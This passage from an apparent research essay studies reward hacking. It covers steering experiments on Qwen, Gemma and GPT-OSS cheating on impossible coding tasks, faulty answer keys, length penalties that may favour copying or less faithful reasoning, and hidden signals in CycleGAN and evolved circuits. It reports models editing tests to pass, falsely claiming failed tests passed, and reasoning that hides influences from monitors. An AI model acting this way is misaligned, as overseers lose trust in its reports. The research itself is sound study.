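On an impossible SWE-bench task, Qwen's task badness, measured as a share of the activations' overall size, rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% in the ten turns before the model first edited a test. In runs that never cheated, it rose by 0.2 percentage points over a matched period. After a hack, it fell to 0.8%, close to its level on a solvable task, while honest runs that kept failing ended at 5.6%.

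No particular level triggered cheating. About 73% of the honest runs reached the level at which other runs cheated. The rise within a run distinguished cheating runs from honest ones better than the level did, but still imperfectly.

Steering gave stronger evidence that task badness affects Qwen's behaviour. On one task, subtracting a small amount of the task-badness direction lowered the share of runs in which Qwen cheated from 97% to 83%, and subtracting more lowered it further. On another task, adding the direction raised the rate from 41% to 87%.

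| Amount subtracted, relative to activation size | Hack rate | Replies after a rejection that mention the contradictory tests, in honest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At 0.25, Qwen still recognised that the tests were impossible, but in runs without a hack it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the submission limit. When it cheated, it typically did so at turn 62 instead of turn 45. Part of the reduction may therefore be delay, and longer runs might have produced more hacks.

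At the 0.5 setting, the hack rate fell to zero because the model had largely stopped recognising failure. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly said that a test had passed, even just after seeing a message that the test had failed. A model in this state doesn't cheat, but it can't report failure either. Someone who measured only the hack rate would have judged this the best setting. The fault would also go unnoticed on a solvable task, where the model is usually right when it says it has passed.

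The other directions the team tried had smaller effects at the 0.25 setting. Subtracting a "desperation" direction lowered the hack rate to 64%, and subtracting a direction for impossible tasks lowered it to 80%. A random direction left it unchanged. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split task badness in two, subtracting the part that resembled negative emotions lowered the rate to 33%, and subtracting the rest lowered it only to 70%. The distress-like part of the pattern therefore seems to matter more for Qwen's cheating than recognising that a task is impossible. But these interventions were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a hack, so that rise probably explains only some of the cheating in ordinary runs.

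In Gemma, subtracting task badness on an impossible coding task lowered the hack rate from 42% to 20%, and adding it raised the rate to 56%. Task badness had no clear effect on a business-writing task from *CheatBench* (2026), a collection that tests cheating in several fields. In that task, a reviewer rejects everything the model submits and keeps showing it where to find a competitor's version. Most runs that cheated opened the competitor's file after at most one rejection, so a long series of failures can't explain why they cheated. The instructions also didn't clearly forbid using the file, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness affects cheating only when the model recognises it as cheating.

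The results for GPT-OSS are weaker. The team gave it difficult programming problems that can be solved honestly, along with a forbidden function that returns the right answer. After 23 failures on one problem, the model wrote, "Since I'm required to create solution, but I can't, I might cheat". Task badness was just as high when the model failed honestly as when it cheated, and lower when it solved the problem. The researchers could therefore use it to detect that GPT-OSS was struggling, but not to predict whether it would cheat.

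Subtracting task badness lowered GPT-OSS's hack rate from 18.7% to 4.0%. One of the two random control directions lowered it further, to 1 run in 146. That direction also made the model write three times as much and raised its share of honest solutions to 60%. The result failed the test the team had set in advance for whether the effect was specific to task badness. In this model, almost any change that leads to longer reasoning might reduce cheating, because the model solves more problems.

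### Wrong answer keys in training

A designer can also set an impossible requirement by mistake. If the answer key to a maths problem is wrong, the grader rejects every correct answer. A model can then earn the reward by giving the same wrong answer as the key, which is unlikely, or by bypassing the grader. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on why current models hack so often, argues that training on such problems would teach models to hack if the grader had a weakness they could find.

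The essay's main example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote and reviewed for testing AI models. The essay says that about a third of the official solutions contained an error. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, reported in May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. The final figure was higher. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

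These errors were in the problems, though, and not necessarily in the answer keys. One of the public examples contained a formula that made no sense, as the problem's author confirmed in a discussion of *Don't over update on FrontierMath results*. A model might still guess the intended question and give the expected answer. The share of problems that no correct reasoning could pass may therefore have been lower than 42%.

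Epoch AI's earlier estimate may be more worrying. After a second review of a random sample, it had estimated that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. If expert reviewers can miss this many errors in a carefully made test, the designers of ordinary training problems probably don't know how many of theirs are impossible. Coding tasks have similar flaws. The essay cites an OpenAI audit of some SWE-bench tasks, in which 18.8% had tests for features that the task description never mentioned.

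A small share of faulty problems can strongly reinforce an exploit during training. In the earlier example of group-relative policy optimisation, one exploit among eight attempts gets an average advantage of about 0.93 when honest attempts succeed half the time. On a problem with a wrong answer key, every honest attempt fails and the exploit's advantage is 2.65. If 10% of the problems are faulty and the model tries the exploit equally often on all problems, the faulty ones supply about 24% of the total push towards the exploit.

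The faulty problems' share of the push toward the exploit grows as the model gets better at the sound problems. Once honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, the exploit's average advantage on a sound problem is only about 0.12, because nearly every attempt in the group earns the same reward. The faulty problems, which make up 10% of the total, then supply about 70% of the push. Correcting the answer keys can remove this source of hacking, which remains however good the model's honest work becomes.

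The essay also suggests that training may teach models not to report failure. Many training environments have no simulated user who could receive such a report, so giving up earns nothing. Where designers do reward reporting failure, they may use obvious cases, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist. A model might then learn to report problems it notices at once, but to keep going when a task turns out to be impossible after hours of work. The essay presents this as speculation and offers no direct evidence about how companies train their models.

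The essay also suggests that training could strengthen "desperate" patterns even if the grader catches every hack. Developers prefer problems that a model usually fails, because the model learns the most from them, so these patterns may often be active in the few attempts that succeed honestly. Reinforcing those attempts might reinforce the patterns too. The essay cites an experiment in which a model learned to hack from examples that contained hacking-related reasoning but no hacks. The experiment shows that filtering out hacks may not be enough, but it does not show that training passes on desperation.

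A designer could respond by rewarding honest reports of failure. In the pair-counting example, the exploit scored 0.6 on average, so a reward of 0.7 for correctly reporting that a problem is impossible would make reporting the best-scoring choice on that problem. But if the script gave 0.7 for any such report, the model could score higher by falsely calling a solvable problem impossible than by working on it honestly for thirty minutes, which scores 0.6.

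The script therefore needs a record of which problems are impossible. Designers can plant impossible problems, as *ImpossibleBench* does, and reward reports of failure only on those. If a problem has a wrong answer key that nobody has noticed, an honest report would still earn nothing, while any exploit that got past the grader would still be rewarded. The planted problems would have to teach the model to report failure in general, including late in a long task.

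## Penalties on the length of reasoning

Developers penalise long reasoning in training to make models cheaper to run. Honest work can still earn a reward under such a penalty, unlike under a test that nobody can pass. A penalised model may replace a careful method with a quicker, less reliable one, but there is little direct evidence that this leads to reward hacking.

### The reward for a short correct answer

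A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens (word fragments) or 2,000 (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026). Longer working costs more and keeps users waiting. When Arora and Zanette asked a small model based on DeepSeek-R1 for the sum of 1 and 1, it wrote more than a page (*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, 2025). Commercial developers also penalise length, and *Stop Overthinking* (2025), a survey of the methods, gives Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 as an example.

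Arora and Zanette trained their models with a reward that depends on both correctness and length:

R = accuracy × (1 − a · s(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a (0 ≤ a < 1) sets the strength of the penalty. The value z is the response's length minus the average length of the model's correct responses to the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of those lengths. The sigmoid function, s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts z to a value between 0 and 1. Since z compares responses only within a problem, hard problems, which often need long working, don't carry a larger penalty than easy ones.

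Suppose a is 0.4. A correct answer one standard deviation longer than average has s(1) ≈ 0.731, so it earns 1 − 0.4 × 0.731 ≈ 0.708. A correct answer one standard deviation shorter than average earns about 0.892. If the long method is always right, the short method has the higher expected reward once it is right more than about 79% of the time (0.708 / 0.892).

| Penalty strength, a | Reward for a long correct answer | Reward for a short correct answer | Accuracy at which the short method pays |
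|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.963 | 0.987 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.927 | 0.973 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.854 | 0.946 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.708 | 0.892 | 79% |

When a is 0.4, every correct answer earns between 0.6 and 1. A method that is right less than 60% of the time therefore can't earn a higher average reward than one that is always right, however short its reasoning is.

These figures hold the average length fixed, but the average falls during training as the model learns to be brief. If the model halves the length of every response, each z stays the same and so does each reward. A response that counted as short at the start may count as long later. The formula sets no target length, so it keeps rewarding cuts until they reduce accuracy too much.

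### Whether brevity makes the task harder

With the penalty weight a set to 0.1, the average response on MATH (competition problems) fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,600, and accuracy fell by 2.2%. With a set to 0.2, the model used 83% fewer tokens on GSM8K (school-level word problems). On the harder AIME competition, it used only 27% fewer, and accuracy fell by 4%. Arora and Zanette suggest that the model wastes more words on easy problems, so it has more to cut there.

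Part of the reduction in length came from fewer checks. At the same setting, the average number of verifications per MATH response fell from 4.6 to 1.5, and the number of times the model backtracked fell from 19.1 to 5.6. Many of the lost checks were probably redundant, since accuracy changed little.

Part of the accuracy loss can come from GRPO's division by the standard deviation instead of from brevity itself. Suppose every attempt in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − a and 1. The mean is 1 − a/2 and the standard deviation is a/√12, so the shortest answer's advantage is

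(a/2) / (a/√12) = √3

The strength of the penalty cancels out, so in such a group a setting of 0.05 favors short responses as strongly as a setting of 0.4. When Arora and Zanette tried the division with a setting of 0.05, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left it out of their method.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, attribute the accuracy loss to inadequate reinforcement learning more generally. Using an improved training recipe with the simplest penalty, a cut-off on length, they shortened responses by over 70% and achieved higher accuracy than any of the earlier methods they compared.

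How much harder a length penalty makes the intended task, if at all, also depends on which answers it covers and how strict it is. If it covers wrong answers too, a short wrong answer scores better than a long one, and on problems that the model nearly always fails, training could teach it to give up early. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* cites evidence that penalising only correct answers can make training more stable, though the reason is still unclear. According to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), some researchers also limit the reward for brevity to prevent a "length collapse" early in training, or penalise long responses less so that the model can still work through difficult questions.

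### Spelling mistakes and missing code

In 2026, two researchers used the same reward to look for side effects of length penalties. They trained Qwen3-4B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-8B on 2,400 maths problems from Arora and Zanette's collection, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Qwen made eight attempts at each problem. The most heavily penalised Qwen model wrote about 15% as much as the original.

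Qwen's accuracy held steady on the 2025 AIME problems, which are newer than its training data. But each test used only 30 problems, with one attempt at each, so this check could miss a moderate decline.

The researchers then studied two tasks outside maths in detail. In one, the model received a text of about 2,500 tokens with a single spelling mistake, "independant", and had to count the mistakes. Before training, Qwen3-4B recited and checked each word, and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with a = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of the wrong answers, it had considered the text a paragraph at a time and reported no mistakes.

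The model chose the quicker method at the start of its reasoning, so training had both changed its strategy and shortened its sentences. When asked to think step by step, it went back to the word-by-word method.

Each accuracy figure comes from 100 attempts, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. The comparison also lacks a control trained without the penalty. The 94% was measured before any reinforcement learning, so the maths training itself could account for some of the drop.

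The other task, rewriting code, did have a control, which was a copy of Qwen trained for 100 steps without a penalty. In each problem, the model received a class, which is a bundle of related functions, and had to turn one of them into a standalone function, update any code that used it, and return the whole program. The penalised copy had trained with a at 0.4 and then for another 60 steps at 0.6. The researchers ran each problem 50 times.

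On two of the problems, the penalised model's accuracy dropped sharply. It wrote the standalone function correctly and began copying the class, but often stopped where the function had been, leaving out the rest of the class. None of the missing code needed changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later function did need updating, performance recovered fully.

They concluded that the model was still doing the essential part of the task and skipping only the copying. This is a generous reading, because the instructions asked for the full program, and a program with missing functions may not work. A second language model that read the first model's reasoning for signs of the omission couldn't detect it.

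Other changes were milder. Given 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the penalised models refused curtly more often and explained why less often, but their compliance rate changed little. On 100 real chat prompts, the researchers found no clear change in Qwen's false claims, confusion, tone or amount of information. They judged none of the side effects severe, but cautioned that both models were small and that cutting responses further might change behaviour more.

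### Whether a careless method is an exploit

A less careful method isn't necessarily reward hacking. A model that skims a text for spelling mistakes is still attempting the intended task, and it gets the right answer only if it finds the mistake. A designer who sets a at 0.4 is willing to trade some accuracy for brevity, and a model that switches to a shorter method with 85% accuracy is making that trade. If the designer dislikes the result, they can lower a.

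Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose a maths problem asks for the hundredth term of a sequence, and the model works out the first four terms, guesses the pattern and gets the right number. This is a quick method that worked if the designer wants only correct answers, but it is an exploit if the designer wants the model to learn how to solve such problems, because a lucky guess earns the same reward for correctness as a solution. Either way, a length penalty gives the guess a higher total reward than a full derivation.

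The missing code doesn't count as reward hacking either, because the model wasn't trained on refactoring problems and leaving out code made it fail the tests. The result does suggest that a constraint can have a lasting effect on a model's policy, since neither copy faced a penalty when tested, but the penalised copy had also trained for longer. The maths problems contained no planted exploit, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would have increased hacking.

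### How a length penalty could reinforce copying

A variation on the earlier example of eight attempts shows how hacking might increase. Suppose a maths prompt leaks the answer. Seven attempts solve the problem honestly in responses of equal length, and one copies the answer in a few words. Without a length penalty, all eight earn a reward of 1, so training doesn't favour copying.

When a is 0.4, the copied answer is 2.65 standard deviations shorter than average and gets a reward of about 0.97, while each honest answer gets about 0.76. The penalty makes training favour copying even though the model's honest attempts always succeed, so a high honest success rate no longer protects against copying.

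This is a prediction from the formula, not an experimental result. Researchers could test it by training models on the maths problems with leaked answers that Wang and colleagues used, and comparing how quickly the models learn to copy the answers with and without the penalty. A length penalty might instead discourage exploits that take a lot of planning, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more exploits on average when models could reason for longer.

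### Whether shorter reasoning hides its influences

A length penalty might make hacking harder to detect if the model saves words by leaving out what influenced its answer. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A common test, which Anthropic has used, is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the sentence changed a model's answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. They suspected that a strong length penalty could make reasoning less faithful by teaching a model to "skip steps" in its written reasoning and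 carry them out internally.

As indirect evidence, they compared responses that gave the same answer but differed in whether they described the hint's influence. The response that left it out was shorter 69% of the time for a Gemini model, 73% for DeepSeek-R1 and 82% for a Qwen model. Some difference is expected, because describing an influence takes words. The comparison also shows only which existing responses a length penalty would favour, not what a model would learn from the penalty.

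Arora and Zanette tested models they had trained with the penalty by using the professor hint and searching the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor".

| Model | Changed answers whose reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 62.2% |
| Penalty of 0.05 | 58.3% |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 48.0% |
| Penalty of 0.2 | 51.8% |
| Penalty of 0.4 | 51.5% |
| Model without reasoning training | 30.1% |

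All the penalised models mentioned the hint less often than the original, although the rate didn't fall steadily as the penalty grew.

The researchers who trained Qwen and Nemotron reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that a word search counts a response as faithful if it mentions the professor, even if it then claims to reason independently. They had a language model judge whether the reasoning said that the answer depended on the hint. By this measure, stronger penalties made reasoning more faithful, both in their own models and in Arora and Zanette's.

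When they used the looser criterion and placed the hint in a similar position, they largely reproduced the earlier figures. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in the criterion and the hint's position.

Shorter responses from the original Qwen model could already be more faithful, but that explained only part of the increase. For the strongest penalty, about 59% of the increase remained after the researchers allowed for the change in length. They also asked models directly whether the hint had been a significant influence, using both a positive and a negative wording to offset any bias towards "yes". The penalised models reported the influence more often, even when judging reasoning written by the original model, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

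Both findings could be correct, because the penalty may mainly have removed passages in which the model mentions the hint but denies relying on it. That would reduce mentions without reducing admissions. Losing those mentions could still matter, since a mention might be enough to prompt someone monitoring the model for exploits to look more closely.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, so the hint test can misclassify it. For some models, more than half of the responses that the hint test flagged as unfaithful were faithful by other measures.

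Broader evidence on length is also mixed. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that allowing longer contexts in training may limit gains in monitorability.

### Reasoning that moves elsewhere

If a length penalty applies only to the reasoning section, the model can move its working into the answer without losing accuracy. It would still solve the problem, but it would be gaming the penalty because it wouldn't save any computation. The designer could prevent this by penalizing the length of the whole response.

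Arora and Zanette and the Qwen and Nemotron researchers counted the whole response, so moving reasoning into the answer would not have reduced their models' penalty. To find out how often models move reasoning this way, researchers could penalise only the reasoning section in one copy of a model and the whole response in another, then compare the lengths of their answers.

A penalty on the length of the whole response also encourages the model to shorten the answer the user needs. This may be why the refactoring model left out code that belonged in its answer.

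Neither way of counting covers computation inside the model, which is the route Chua and Evans had in mind. They cite earlier work showing that models can learn to do long multiplication without writing out the steps. If a model learned to skip written steps on other tasks too, it could save words without losing accuracy, but a monitor would have less reasoning to read.

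## Side channels in image translation, concept models and evolved machines

Image translation provides the clearest evidence that a training constraint can create a side channel. Some systems must translate a picture so that the original can later be recovered from the translation, and they learn to do this by storing information about the original in variations too faint for a person to see. A similar incentive can arise in models that must predict a label through named concepts. Artificial evolution has also produced circuits and robots that got around a restriction in unexpected ways, though some of these solutions are arguably legitimate.

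### Two generators and a round trip

CycleGAN is a method for translating images between two styles without matched pairs of examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One *generator* network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. Two *discriminator* networks, one for photographs and one for maps, learn to tell real images from generated ones. A generator scores better when its output fools the discriminator.

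Fooling the discriminator isn't enough, because F could draw a convincing map of somewhere else. CycleGAN therefore adds a penalty called the *cycle-consistency loss*:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph and y is a map. The loss measures how much each image changes when one generator translates it and the other translates it back. It is meant to make F draw the right roads and buildings, because G should need them to rebuild the photograph.

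The penalty does help with the intended task. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) added it to MUNIT, a translation method that normally works without it, and found that the translations preserved scene layout more reliably.

### Why a plain map is not enough

One map fits many photographs. A building may be the same grey shape on the map whether its roof is light or dark, and the map may leave out the trees. Suppose two photographs, x₁ and x₂, differ only in such details, so that both have the same correct map, m. G produces a single photograph from m, which can't match both originals. By the triangle inequality, the two errors have a minimum total:

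‖G(m) − x₁‖ + ‖G(m) − x₂‖ ≥ ‖x₁ − x₂‖

For example, if a roof pixel has a brightness of 100 in one photograph and 160 in the other, the errors add up to at least 60, or an average of 30 per photograph, whatever brightness G outputs.

F can avoid this error by making the roof on the map one brightness level lighter whenever the real roof is light. A person wouldn't notice a change of one level in 256, but G can learn to detect it, and both errors fall to zero. A map of 256 by 256 pixels could carry 65,536 bits this way, one per pixel.

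A plain map, one with no hidden signal, therefore can't allow exact reconstruction. If the cycle-consistency loss has weight w, a plain map incurs an average loss of at least 30w on the roof pixel, while a map with a hidden signal incurs none. Raising w increases the hidden signal's advantage, as long as the discriminator doesn't detect it.

### How the signal came to light

Chu and colleagues noticed that the reconstructed photographs contained details missing from the maps. In one case, G reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof was solid grey on the map. They saw the same effect with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and in models trained on other types of image. Increasing the local contrast of a generated map revealed fine variations in areas that had looked empty.

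They then altered the generated maps to find out what G depended on:

- Random noise with a standard deviation of just 3 levels in 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did.
- Noise that varied more smoothly across the map had little effect, so most of the information about the photograph was in fine pixel-level variations and not in the visible roads and buildings.
- Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction.

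To see how the signal represented a single object, the researchers pasted a tree onto a grass field in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. Each change spread far beyond the tree's position, although G could still draw the tree without the distant part. Adding the same change to a completely different map didn't always produce a tree.

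The team could also change almost any map imperceptibly so that G produced a photograph of their choice. The necessary changes became smaller as CycleGAN's training continued, which suggests that G was becoming more sensitive to the signal while F was learning to write it.

In reinforcement learning, a model has to try an exploit before training can strengthen it. CycleGAN's training can build up a hidden signal gradually, without a complete one first appearing by chance, because each update calculates how a small change to every pixel of the map would affect the reconstruction, then adjusts F to reduce the error.

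This case meets all three conditions for a constraint to induce reward hacking. The constraint also created the need for the side channel, because nothing else in the objective rewards F for recording the colour of a roof. In the pair-counting task, by contrast, copying the answers would earn the reward even without a time limit.

Whether the signal is an exploit depends on how accurate the visible translation is. If the map is accurate, the faint variations do little harm to someone who only wants a map. But Bashkirova and colleagues show a case where CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly. The penalty was meant to make the translation preserve the picture's content, but the model got a good reconstruction score without doing so.

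### Attempts to remove the signal

Bashkirova and colleagues tested two defences. The first added random noise to each translated image during training, before the other generator received it. The second added a discriminator that sees an original image and its reconstruction in random order and guesses which is the reconstruction. They reasoned that an ordinary discriminator misses hidden signals because it never sees real and generated versions of the same scene. It is less clear why the added discriminator should catch them, since a perfect reconstruction would fool it too.

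The team used aerial photographs with their maps, and frames from the video game GTA V with label maps that colour each pixel by type of object. To measure how much a model relied on hidden information, they changed every pixel of the translated image to the nearest colour that a real map would use. This removes the faint variations that can carry hidden information, so a larger increase in reconstruction error means the model relied on them more.

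| Training method | Added error, game frames | Added error, aerial photographs | Labelling accuracy, game frames | Labelling accuracy, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CycleGAN | 27.4 | 21.8 | 22.6% | 23.3% |
| With noise | 9.2 | 12.3 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| With the extra discriminator | 11.4 | 7.5 | 23.7% | 24.1% |

Both defences made the model rely less on hidden information and slightly improved its translations, but neither eliminated the signal. With the extra discriminator, for instance, the model still hid some information about road markings.

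Some of the improvement on the game frames may come from a weaker constraint. The standard model used a cycle-consistency weight of 10 in each direction, while the noise version used 5 and 3, and the version with the extra discriminator used 1.5 and 1. The aerial results are a cleaner test of noise because both models used weights of 10. The added error still fell from 21.8 to 12.3.

Lowering the weights without adding a defence made the translations of the game frames unreliable. The penalty that encourages the hidden signal also keeps the translation tied to the original, so a designer can't simply remove it.

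A method that relies little on hidden information can still translate poorly. UNIT, another translation method, had an added error of only 6.4 on the game frames, but its labelling accuracy was 7.5%, a third of CycleGAN's.

Information theory helps explain why noise weakens the signal without removing it. If each pixel has independent Gaussian noise of power N, a signal of power S can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits per pixel. A signal as strong as the noise could carry half a bit per pixel, or 32,768 bits in a 256-by-256 image. Even a signal with 1% of the noise's power could carry about 470 bits, enough to record the colours of several roofs. A network may not learn such an efficient code, but noise alone doesn't rule one out.

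Blurring, flipping and rotating the images worked less well in face editing. In *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied StarGAN, a system that edits facial features and must be able to undo its edits. When StarGAN added glasses to a face, wrinkles and moles disappeared, but they came back when it removed the glasses. The generator kept hiding information even when the researchers applied these transformations to its output during training. Flipping or rotating an image only moves the signal, so a network can learn to read it in its new position.

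The hidden information also interfered with later edits. When Gao and colleagues requested a different change to an already edited face, the output tended to look like the original photograph, because the generator was using the hidden signal instead of the new instruction.

One existing remedy requires the generator to return the same picture when the requested change is zero. Gao and colleagues found that this also kept faces the same when an edit was supposed to change them. They instead passed the fine detail of the original directly to the final layers of the generator, and added a discriminator that checks for such detail in the output. Passing the detail forward makes the intended solution easier, since the generator no longer has to recreate every wrinkle. They report more detailed edits than earlier methods produced.

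That remedy suits face editing because the wrinkles belong in the finished picture. A map shouldn't show the texture of every roof, so Chu and colleagues proposed, as future work, adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels. F could store the missing information there openly, without altering the visible map.

### When no information is missing

Missing information can't be the only cause. Bashkirova and colleagues also trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another performing the same action, with the same background, lighting and viewpoint. Each image therefore had one correct translation, and a model could in principle have reconstructed the original from it without a hidden signal.

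CycleGAN's reconstructions were still sensitive to faint noise, with a score of 6.5 on the team's measure. Training with noise reduced the score to 1.1 and cut the translation error from 32.5 to 22.2, with the cycle-consistency weights unchanged. The researchers concluded that the hidden signal appears even in one-to-one translation.

A hidden code may be easier to learn than an honest translation, even when an honest translation is feasible, and this could explain the result. But the evidence is indirect. Sensitivity to noise could have other causes, and the team didn't extract the signal or test whether it was easier to learn.

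### Concept scores that carry extra information

A *concept bottleneck model* has to predict a label through concepts that people have named. In a bird classifier, for example, one part of the model scores a picture for concepts such as "has webbed feet", and another part predicts the species from those scores alone. A person can then read the reasons for a prediction and correct any concept the model got wrong.

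The named concepts may not contain enough information to determine the label. Suppose the only concept is "has webbed feet", and the model has to distinguish ducks from gulls, which are equally common in the pictures. Both birds have webbed feet, so a model whose score reflects only that concept gives both a 1 and predicts the species correctly only 50% of the time.

If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, the model can give ducks 0.99 and gulls 0.98. A person would read both as "yes", but the part that predicts the species can separate the birds perfectly by checking whether the score is above 0.985. This is called *leakage*, because the score carries information that its name doesn't describe.

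Suppose training minimises the label loss plus w times the concept loss, where each loss is the average of −ln(p) and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A model that doesn't leak has no concept loss, but it has to guess the species, which gives it a label loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A leaking model has almost no label loss and a small concept loss. Leakage therefore lowers the total loss when w times that concept loss is less than about 0.693.

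| Score for ducks | Score for gulls | Concept loss | Leakage pays if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.164 | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 46 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.0015 | 462 |

Increasing w forces the model to move the two scores closer together, but a smaller difference can carry the same information. Similarly, the discriminator in CycleGAN forces the signal to be faint enough to avoid detection. The calculation shows that leakage can improve the training score, but it doesn't estimate how often trained models learn to leak information.

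The constraint creates the need for the side channel, as it does in CycleGAN. Without the bottleneck, the model could identify the species from the whole picture and would gain nothing by distorting a concept score. A length penalty on written reasoning might create a similar incentive.

Leakage can also occur when training doesn't reward the concept scorer for it. A designer might train the scorer first, using only the concept labels, then freeze it and train the part that predicts the species. Ducks might still get slightly lower scores, perhaps because their feet are more often under water in the pictures, and the second part could learn to use that difference. In this case, the designer has failed to close a side channel that already existed.

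The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before predicting the label. In the example, this reduces accuracy to 50%, which shows that the concept is insufficient. With k yes-or-no concepts, the model can distinguish at most 2ᵏ labels, so ten species need at least four concepts. When there are several concepts, the model could still identify the species by giving a false "yes" on one of them, even after rounding, but a person could catch that error by looking at the picture.

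Adding a useful concept, such as "has a broad, flat bill", would make the intended solution feasible and remove the incentive to leak. The designer could also add an unnamed score for any remaining information, much like Chu and colleagues' fourth channel, and test how much the prediction depends on it. But the model might send most of its information through that score, and the named concepts would then explain very little.

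### A tone detector without a clock

Artificial evolution is another form of optimisation. A program scores a population of candidate designs, then produces the next generation by copying the best ones, recombining them and making random changes. The score, called *fitness*, serves as the reward.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used this method to configure 100 logic cells on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock or external timing components, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

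Fitness depended on the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. Initially, small effects in the measuring equipment gave some credit to circuits that passed the input straight to the output, and evolution got stuck on them. Thompson recalibrated the measure so that these circuits scored zero.

Thompson tested the 50 circuits in each generation on the real chip, not in a simulation. No circuit in the first generation could do the task, but by about generation 4,100 the best one appeared to do it perfectly.

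The final circuit needed only 32 cells. Thompson identified them by holding other cells' outputs constant and checking whether performance suffered. Some of the 32 had no wired connection through which they could affect the output. He suggested they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis indicated that they fine-tuned delays in nearby signals.

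A digital circuit designer would consider this influence a side channel, because digital design assumes that unconnected cells don't affect one another. But Thompson wanted evolution to use all the physical behaviour of the chip, including behaviour that designers normally exclude to keep a circuit understandable. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) therefore includes the circuit among unexpected but valid solutions.

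The circuit had weaknesses that would matter in a product. It worked across the 10°C temperature range that occurred during evolution, but became less reliable when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another design from the final population was within 0.1% of perfect fitness there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

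Whether the circuit counts as an exploit therefore depends on the intended task. The circuit succeeds if the task is to separate two tones on that part of that chip. But if the design is meant to work on any chip of the same model, the fitness test leaves out a requirement, which Thompson planned to add by testing each design on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

Withholding a clock made conventional designs harder but left the chip's physical behaviour available, so the circuit fits the conditions on relative difficulty. It also meant the circuit had to keep time some other way. But Thompson regarded a clock as a constraint too, because it restricts when the parts of a circuit can interact. He ran no matching experiment with a clock, so it is unclear whether withholding one caused evolution to use the unconnected cells. Evolution might have used them anyway,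 since the fitness measure didn't discourage it.

### A robot that walked on its elbows

In another case that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage such as a broken leg. They first used a simulator to evolve a large library of gaits for it to draw on. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground.

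One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground all the time. The researchers expected no gait to meet this requirement, but the search produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The simulator ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position didn't count against it.

The requirement rules out ordinary walking but not walking on elbows, because it covers only contact with the feet. In that sense, the constraint created the need for an unusual gait. But the gait is arguably a legitimate solution, because the researchers wanted a varied library of gaits for a damaged robot, and a robot with six broken feet might need to walk this way.

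The same behaviour could be an exploit if the designer had limited foot contact as a proxy for something else, such as preventing scratches on the floor. A robot that scraped its elbows across the floor would meet the requirement but still do the damage, because the requirement only measures contact at the feet.

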